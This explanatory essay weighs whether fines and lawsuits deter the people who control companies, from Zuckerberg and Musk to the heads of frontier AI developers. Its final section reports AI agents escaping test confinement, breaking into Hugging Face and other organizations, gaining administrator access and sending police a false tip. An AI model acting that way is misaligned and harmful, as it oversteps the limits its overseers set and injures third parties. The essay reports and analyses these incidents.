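A fund cannot outvote a founder who holds 60% of the votes. In *Controlling Externalities*, Dharmapala and Khanna (2021) considered whether controlling shareholders own enough other companies to care about harm to those companies, and found that these shareholders' personal wealth is typically undiversified. An undiversified controller may fear ruining his own firm, but he has little financial reason to care about other firms. Dharmapala and Khanna conclude that this makes government regulation more important.

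### Zuckerberg and the $5 billion penalty

The founder in the table resembles Mark Zuckerberg, who in 2019 owned about 13% of Facebook and had almost 58% of the votes. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, concluded that Facebook had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about who could see their information. In July 2019, the company agreed to pay $5 billion, which the FTC said was almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty any regulator had imposed before.

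The penalty was also less than three months of Facebook's 2018 profit. The company had told investors in April to expect a penalty of between $3 billion and $5 billion, so although the shares rose by almost 2% on the day newspapers reported the deal, the rise doesn't show that investors thought the penalty was trivial. The original scandal had frightened them much more. On the first trading day after it broke, the shares fell almost 7%, which took more than $35 billion off the company's value and nearly $5 billion off Zuckerberg's stake. The shares recovered within about two months.

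The settlement imposed no fine on Zuckerberg. Two of the five commissioners voted against it, partly because they thought it let him and other executives off too easily. The settlement did require Facebook to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company was complying. A false certification could expose him personally to civil and criminal penalties. That risk may have influenced him more than losing 1% of his fortune.

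Shareholders then filed suit in Delaware on the company's behalf against Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and executives. They claimed that Facebook could have settled for about $100 million and had paid billions more so that the FTC would not name Zuckerberg personally. The defendants denied it. If the claim was true, protecting Zuckerberg, who controlled the company, cost the other shareholders about $4.3 billion and cost him about $640 million through his shares. A board that could have dismissed him would have had much less reason to agree to such a settlement.

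The trial began in July 2025. On its second day, before Zuckerberg testified, the parties settled for $190 million, less than 4% of the FTC penalty. The money goes to the company, so a controlling shareholder gets part of it back through his shares.

It is hard to say whether the penalty changed Facebook's conduct. The company, now called Meta, says it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy program since 2019, which is more than the penalty. But in 2023 the FTC accused it of breaking the new order too, which Meta disputed. The order's detailed requirements may have changed how Meta runs its privacy program, while the fine may have done little to change what Zuckerberg wanted from the business.

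### Musk and the SEC

The SEC penalized Elon Musk personally. Musk was chairman and chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and owned about a fifth of it. In August 2018, he tweeted that he was considering buying out its other shareholders at $420 a share and had "funding secured." The SEC sued him for fraud, alleging that he had not agreed on even the main terms with any investor, and asked a court to ban him from running any public company.

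Tesla's shares fell 14% the next day, and Musk's stake lost around $1.4 billion. A day later he settled without admitting or denying the accusation. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, he gave up the chairmanship for three years, and Tesla agreed to have someone approve any tweet that might affect its share price. He remained chief executive, and the shares rose 17% when trading resumed.

Musk's $20 million fine was about a thousandth of his wealth at the time. Within a week, he mocked the SEC on Twitter as the "Shortseller Enrichment Commission." In December, he told a television interviewer that he did not respect the agency and that nobody was reviewing most of his tweets. The following February, he tweeted a production forecast without approval, and the SEC asked a judge to hold him in contempt. The two sides settled again and agreed on a list of topics that he needed approval to tweet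 about. In 2020, he tweeted that Tesla's share price was too high, and it fell about 10% that day.

Musk later tried to have the agreement thrown out, and lost in every court. That suggests it restricted him, or at least that he disliked it, but nobody knows what he would have tweeted without it. A jury also found in 2023 that he and Tesla did not owe investors damages for the original tweets, so he may have thought he had done little wrong. In January 2025, the SEC sued him again, alleging that he was late to disclose his purchases of Twitter shares, which let him underpay by at least $150 million for further shares.

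Being banned from running Tesla would have cost Musk far more than $20 million. But if the 14% fall is any guide, it would also have cost Tesla's other shareholders, whom the SEC was trying to protect, more than $5 billion. Removing a founder hurts everyone else more when the company depends heavily on him. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, acknowledged this difficulty when he announced the settlement, noting that a company's success may depend on the skills of particular individuals.

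## What is at stake for the people who control frontier AI developers

When the SEC asked a court to ban Musk from running public companies, Tesla's board also had the power to dismiss him. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic* reports that his AI company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX. Nobody at SpaceX can dismiss him without his consent. A few people have the final say at each of the leading American developers, but they differ in how much they own and in who could remove them.

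### Who can dismiss the chief executive

| Developer | Who chooses the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The board |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders have 50.1% of the votes for the rest | The board |
| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with a little over half of the votes | The board |
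| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk, with about 85% of the votes before the June 2026 share offering | Holders of class B shares, mainly Musk |

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still formally controls it. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization that put its business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's board consists of seven independent directors and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by critics of the deal, says that the Foundation can also halt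 the release of a model. It says that only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors, but that others can also remove them.

The California Attorney General's office negotiated concessions to ensure that OpenAI puts safety first, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). But the Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* valued that stake at $130 billion initially, slightly less than Microsoft's 27% stake. By the end of 2025, the Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If blocking a release cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose around $1.7 billion that it could have spent on charity, so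 its directors might hesitate to block one for much the same reason as ordinary shareholders.

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors, who had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, fired Altman and said he had lost their confidence. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for his return. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he was back within five days and that two of the three directors who had fired him resigned.

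Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, divides control between a trust and its founders. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) summarizes the voting rules in the company's prospectus. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders share a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four founders can decide. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own.

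The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it would have to act through the directors it elects. Even then, the founders and employees together may be able to overrule the trust, according to the blogger thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Anthropic has used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, on the committee that deals with board nominations.

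Google and Meta have ordinary dual-class structures. Sundar Pichai runs Google as a hired executive, so Page and Brin could have him dismissed, while at Meta, Zuckerberg would have to agree to his own removal. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) reports that only SpaceX's class B shareholders can remove Musk as chairman or chief executive. Bebchuk, who co-wrote the study of pay at Bear Stearns and Lehman, told Wang and Binnie that this was uncommon, because controlling shareholders usually leave dismissal to the board and rely on their power to replace its members.

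SpaceX's shareholders would also find it hard to sue. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports that a provision permitted by Texas law blocks suits by shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price. At Tesla, an investor with nine shares was able to challenge Musk's pay in court. The article also reports that Musk holds about 94% of SpaceX's class B shares. Musk once said that he wanted enough control over Tesla to keep it on a good path, but not so much that he couldn't be thrown out if he went crazy.

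### Investors with a stake in both sides

Several large technology companies own parts of competing developers. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Google also builds its own frontier models. Amazon has committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia has committed $30 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Microsoft, long OpenAI's main backer, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Microsoft and Nvidia bought more shares in a private sale alongside Anthropic's share offering, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Siegler's *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026) describes such stakes as hedges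 that do not give the investors control.

In theory, these investors, like index funds, should care less than a founder does about which developer wins, and might prefer that neither take risks just to get ahead.

But the same investors sell the developers chips and computing power. Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. Amazon, Google and Nvidia could lose a lot of sales if the race slowed, so they have a reason to want both developers to keep moving fast. Part of the OpenAI deal may also reward speed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026) cites a report that Amazon will pay $35 billion of its investment only if OpenAI goes public or achieves artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work.

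Amazon and Google have limited formal power over Anthropic because their shares carry almost no votes. They could still put pressure on it by refusing to supply computing or to invest again. Microsoft also had influence without a vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, when it helped to bring Sam Altman back as chief executive.

### The maximum penalties

Most of the new laws on frontier AI punish a developer for failing to disclose or manage risks, whether or not anyone is hurt. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for instance if a developer breaks its published safety plan or fails to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose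 models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with steady revenue of $40 billion a year, a $1 million fine is about 13 minutes of revenue, and a fine of 3% of annual revenue is about eleven days. A state penalty would have to exceed $100 million to cost such a developer one day's revenue. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315.

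Frontier AI developers are growing so fast that last year's revenue is a poor guide to what they can afford now. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026). Anthropic had $4.6 billion, according to the Greek business site newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. These are the right figures for calculating an EU fine in 2026, but how quickly each firm could earn the money back depends on its current rate of revenue.

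The only available revenue figure for OpenAI is an unaudited run rate, which scales up a recent period's revenue to a full year. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives it as $50 billion, citing an unnamed source who described what OpenAI had told investors. For Anthropic, the table uses revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is also unaudited.

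| Maximum penalty | OpenAI would earn it in | Anthropic would earn it in |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation ($1m) | 11 minutes | 8 minutes |
| New York, first violation ($1m) | 11 minutes | 8 minutes |
| New York, later violation ($3m) | 32 minutes | 23 minutes |
| EU, 3% of 2025 turnover ($393m for OpenAI, $138m for Anthropic) | about 3 days | about 18 hours |

The maximum EU fine will soon be larger. If the Commission fined Anthropic in 2027, the maximum would be over $1 billion, because it would be based on turnover for 2026, which had already reached $33.2 billion by the end of September. Alphabet's revenue exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and Meta's was about $200 billion, so if the Commission counted all of it, their maximum fines would be more than $12 billion and about $6 billion respectively.

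State penalties can add up if prosecutors find many violations, and developers can also be sued over actual harm. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. That maximum is three times the largest single fine Meta could face under Article 101.

### Releasing now or waiting

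Suppose a developer has finished a model and could either release it now or spend another month on safety work. If it cares only about money, it releases the model now when

V > q × F + d × L

Here V is what the developer gains by not waiting, q is the chance of a fine and F is the size of the fine. In the last term, d is how much a month of extra work would lower the probability of a disaster, and L is what the developer itself would lose in one.

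Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If waiting would cost it a tenth of one month's revenue (a fraction invented for illustration), V is $565 million. A $1 million fine from California would offset less than 0.2% of that, and a $138 million EU fine would offset about a quarter, even if the developer were certain to be fined. If fourth-quarter revenue matched the third quarter's, the maximum EU fine based on 2026 turnover would be about $1.5 billion, and the developer would wait if it put the chance of paying that much at about 38% or more.

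L matters much more. At the offer price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. If a disaster would wipe out the company, then even with no fine at all it should wait a month whenever doing so lowered the probability of disaster by more than

$565 million ÷ $1.1 trillion ≈ 0.05%

or about 1 in 2,000. A company worth this much has a strong reason to be careful, at least about disasters that would destroy it.

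The answer changes if a month's delay lets a rival get ahead for good. Suppose this would reduce the company's value by 5%, or $55 billion. To be worthwhile, the delay would then have to lower the probability of disaster by about 5 percentage points, a hundred times as much as before. The developer counts the whole $55 billion as a cost of waiting, although society as a whole would lose very little of it because most would pass to the rival's shareholders.

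Nobody has a reliable figure for d. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, CityNews, 2026). That guess covers the whole future of the technology, and the effect of delaying one model by a month must be far smaller. He has also written that an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026).

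These two views explain why a developer might want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. Suppose that a year's delay by the whole industry would cut the probability of a bad outcome from 25% to 20%, and that such an outcome would make Anthropic worthless. The delay would be worth 5% of Anthropic's $1.1 trillion value, or $55 billion, to its shareholders, and no rival would gain on it. If Anthropic waited alone, the probability might fall by only half a percentage point. That would be worth $5.5 billion, which is less than its customers now bring in each month, and competitors would have a year to take those customers.

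### What a fine doesn't weigh against

The inequality describes a company, but a person makes the decision. If that person owns a fraction s of the company, the condition becomes

s × V + B > s × (q × F + d × L) + K

where B is what they gain personally by going ahead, apart from their shares, and K is what they expect to lose personally, such as their job or their safety. As of February 2026, Altman held no equity in OpenAI, according to The Decoder. For him s is zero, which leaves

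B > K

A fine on OpenAI affects his choice only if it makes him more likely to lose his position or damages his reputation. Profits also affect his choice only through his position and reputation, so this arrangement also spares him the temptation to take risks for profit that a large shareholding would create.

Amodei held about 245 million shares in September 2026, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. That was roughly 1.4% of the company, counting all convertible securities as shares. His share of the maximum EU fine of $138 million would be about $1.9 million. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so charities would bear most of that loss.

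So B could easily be the deciding factor. At Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei called the arrival of machine intelligence one of the seminal moments in human history and said "we have a rare opportunity to shape it for the better." Anthropic's prospectus describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." People who think this way may care a lot about staying at the frontier, where they can influence governments, set an example for rivals and perhaps be remembered in history. We can't put a dollar figure on that, but someone with $20 billion would presumably pay more than $1.9 million for it.

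Ambition of this kind needn't make a founder reckless, because one who wants history to remember him well has a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe. But he may also believe that he is the person best able to prevent one, and that belief could lead him to take risks he would otherwise avoid.

Suppose each developer thinks that the chance of disaster is 2% if it leads the field and 3% if a rival does. Each then believes that releasing its model lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, even though the release carries a 2% risk. A developer who believes this would see a fine as a penalty for making the world safer. But if five developers all believe it, all five release their models, and at least four of them are wrong about being the safest. As with the winner's curse, the most confident developers may well be those with the worst judgment.

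### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published safety commitments, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped the promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if it stopped while less careful developers carried on.

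That is the reasoning in the inequality, with a rival's progress raising V and lowering d. It is good evidence that competition influences even a company whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety. It is weaker evidence about their motives, because a developer that didn't want to lose revenue could give the same explanation, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. The change also came before some of the heaviest commercial pressure. By June, Anthropic had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so the weaker promise does not seem to have deterred investors.

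The episode also shows a weakness in penalties that depend on what a developer has promised. If California fines a developer for breaking its own safety plan, the developer can avoid the fine by promising less in its plan.

Anthropic has since asked for a slowdown that would bind its rivals too. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. But thezvi reads the prospectus as clear evidence that Anthropic won't slow down by itself, beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He adds that the core of its business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic also has to pay $69.8 billion for computing and other purchases within twelve months, or nearly $6 billion a month, whether or not it releases anything. It had $131.8 billion in cash and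 short-term investments, so it could probably afford a short pause, but a long one would be much harder.

### The chief executive Nvidia couldn't do without

The prospect of dismissal changed the chief executive's mind in the first example, and dismissal is one of the few penalties that might influence an executive who doesn't care about money. The threat works only if the board can carry it out. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use but doesn't compete with them to build frontier models, is a recent test. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, owns less than 4% of the company and has no extra votes, so on paper his board could dismiss him more easily than Meta's could dismiss Zuckerberg.

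*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early November, Huang acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned on November 12 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, and Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value over the following days. On November 17, the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but by November 23 it had reinstated him after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Trump claimed credit in a television interview, saying "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Action News Jax, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

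Huang's usefulness to shareholders and his standing with the president both helped him. Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% on the day he returned. Some of the earlier $1 trillion loss probably had other causes, because investors were losing confidence in AI shares generally that month. The one-day jump is harder to attribute to a change in the wider market, although it may partly reflect relief that the government saw no security problem, which made harsh action against Nvidia less likely. Even if only half of the rise was due to Huang, a board that dismissed him would cost its shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars.

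Political support isn't permanent. In 2025, Trump said he had once considered breaking up Nvidia, which had over 90% of the AI chip market. He dropped the idea when aides told him how hard it would be, according to *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025). Huang's lobbying later helped persuade the administration to let Nvidia sell more chips to China. But Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and have promised to investigate the company and its leaders, so Huang's friendship with Trump, which saved his job, may later harm Nvidia.

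The Huang case is limited evidence about deterrence. His offense was personal, and Mint's *Jensen Huang is back at Nvidia as CEO* reports that Trump said the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct. A president might not defend an executive whose product had killed people. Huang also lost his job for 11 days, which must have been frightening. Still, his return and Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 suggest that a board's legal power to dismiss a successful AI executive can have little effect in practice. Investors and staff pressed OpenAI to reinstate Altman, and the White House pressed Nvidia to reinstate Huang.

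Frontier developers may have similar protection. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI joined Huang in signing a voluntary accord on AI safety with Trump in September 2026. OpenAI was also in talks with the administration in June about the government taking a stake, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, any fine that lowered the share price would also cost the government money.

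### What they could lose without any fine

The people who run frontier developers still have a lot to lose. Anthropic's founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. A scandal that cut the share price by 10% would cost them about $15 billion, roughly a thousand times their portion of the maximum EU fine for 2026. They have agreed not to sell for up to a year after the listing, so they couldn't avoid the loss by selling quickly. Research on controlling shareholders suggests that owners with most of their wealth in one firm are more cautious with it, though the founders' charitable pledges may weaken that effect.

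Staff can leave, and departures have seriously damaged a developer before. Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and investors now value the two competitors about equally. In 2024, Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, quit, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and joined Anthropic within weeks. Anthropic has only about 5,300 employees and brings in an average of $6.6 million in revenue per employee each year. A few dozen key researchers are probably worth far more than that to the company. But employees don't always push for caution, and OpenAI's staff helped to bring Altman back when his dismissal threatened the value of their shares.

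Customers have more direct influence. Five of them accounted for 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Losing one would cost the company far more than any state penalty. Business customers share confidential data with a developer and build products on its models, so they have good reason to leave one they can't trust, and they have several competitors to choose from. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, companies that had relied entirely on its models looked for an alternative, and Anthropic benefited, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. But studies of other industries suggest that customers would react much more to a leak of their own data than to a model that helped a stranger commit a crime.

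Share sales give the people who control a developer even more to lose. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and may go public as early as 2027. Its latest reported valuation is $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), so a safety failure that lowered its value by even 1% would cost its owners $12.5 billion. A developer that issues a prospectus must also describe its risks to investors, who can sue if it misleads them.

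A coming share sale can also encourage haste, because investors pay more for growth. In the weeks before Anthropic's listing, prospective buyers cut their estimates of its value from as much as $2 trillion to between $1.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion. The prospectus had warned of catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity, but the cuts came after a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares. A listing also lets some of a company's people start selling their shares. Anthropic's founders have to wait, but other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day.

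## What legal action and bad publicity have changed at AI developers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Reports of other incidents at OpenAI and its competitors followed, and then investigations and lawsuits. These events are the first real test of whether legal action and bad publicity make frontier developers more careful.

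### The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents

About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned what its agents were doing only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the attack on July 21. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and said that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed."

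A fine can influence the managers who decide which models to test, how securely to confine them and how closely to watch them, but it can't deter the agents themselves.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three organizations during cybersecurity tests. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, including the SEC's, though OpenAI said they had reached no private information. In October, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that Anthropic's models had tried to get into government sites, and that one had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and organizations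 that test models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Most of the known victims were outsiders who had not agreed to take part in a test, so this was largely third-party harm.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls this the first state lawsuit specifically over the cyberattacks.

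Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it tested its models and by letting agents into other people's systems. He also alleges that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a large part of the community. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

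OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these self-reported cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to test its models more safely, return any money it gained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. He has named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalty would be

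80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI takes in that much about every four minutes. But the court could count many more violations. In a case about misleading marketing of pelvic implants, California's courts treated Johnson & Johnson's many misleading communications as separate violations, and the company owed $302 million. If the court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each of them as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

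It is hard to guess how much disgorgement would add, since agents don't earn anything during a test. The court would have to work out how much of OpenAI's later profit, if any, came from testing its models unsafely.

A court order to change its testing could matter more to OpenAI than any payment. For instance, if a judge required proof that each test environment was secure, experiments might take much longer, and breaking the order would put the company in contempt of court.

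Bonta has not named any executive as a defendant, although he has included 100 unidentified ones so that he can add people or companies later. Altman held no equity in OpenAI as of February, so a penalty on the company would cost him nothing directly.

OpenAI has replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that since the attack, the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

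California also has a reason not to ruin OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

### Other lawsuits and investigations

Several other authorities are investigating or suing AI developers. All of the lawsuits in the table are against OpenAI.

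| Authority | Date in 2026 | Main concern | What it seeks or could impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 1 | ChatGPT's safety | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages, disgorgement |
| European Commission | First requests for information on August 29 | Safety testing, and later the attacks | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Federal Trade Commission | Confirmed its inquiry on September 30 | Risks to consumers | Nothing announced |
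| Eight more states | October 14 | ChatGPT's effects on users, and the attacks | Penalties, damages, limits on self-improving AI |
| California | November 16 | The attacks | Court order, disgorgement, $2,500 per violation |
| Oregon | November 17 | Harm to children | At least $2.035 billion |

As of early December 2026, none of these cases was known to have led to a fine.

Florida is unusual in suing Sam Altman as well as OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Even if the state won penalties against him, OpenAI might be able to reimburse him under Delaware law.

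The eight states that sued in October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure those models share human values. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that, and OpenAI's business depends on building better models, so such an order would be far more serious for the company than a fine.

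Oregon based its $2.035 billion claim against OpenAI on the number of children in the state who use or have access to ChatGPT, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). That amount is about 15 days of OpenAI's revenue. Claims that grow with the number of people harmed can reach amounts that a large developer would notice.

The FTC began its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. On October 14, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information. Engadget reports that the agency also plans to seek testimony from their top executives.

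The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. On November 6, it asked them how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January.

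The Commission may have trouble proving a violation, because some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who replied that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market. A fine could also provoke Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

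SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has played little part in these cases so far. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. In May, OpenAI had promised in a published safety plan to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then made three major releases without any of these ratings. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It assessed the models under an older safety framework, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't cover loss of control.

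Even if the Midas Project is right, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and he based both of his claims in November on much older laws.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI and Anthropic made their best-known changes before any state sued over the attacks. In August, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

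In late September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation in which its most capable models could use tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that got past restrictions on internet access on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to agents' earlier visits to government websites. Days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

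OpenAI also said it was moving tests to more isolated environments and investing significantly more in its ability to step in quickly when agents misbehave.

### Why they may have changed

Lawsuits over the attacks can't have caused the changes in August and September by themselves, because no state had filed one yet. But the developers could easily have expected such lawsuits. Florida had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and the EU's enforcement powers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the attack.

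The fines in the new AI laws are a weak explanation for OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI takes in about $1.9 billion in revenue every two weeks. If the pause cost the company even 1% of that, it cost $19 million, or 19 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53. The prospect of paying large damages after a second attack is a more plausible motive, because a company that has publicly acknowledged a danger would find it hard to persuade a court that carrying on as before was reasonable.

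The developers also had good reasons to stop besides legal action and bad publicity. Bonta alleges that agents had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems, which any company would want to prevent. Businesses are also unlikely to pay for agents that ignore instructions.

This explanation fits the August pauses well, because they mostly affected training and testing in which agents might escape and did not stop the companies from selling. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that leading developers kept releasing models even as their chief executives called for a slowdown.

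Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up the revenue from a new model while preparing to sell shares to the public. This is some evidence of sincere concern. But an agent that exceeded its authority inside customers' systems could have driven those customers away, so shelving it may also have been the most profitable choice.

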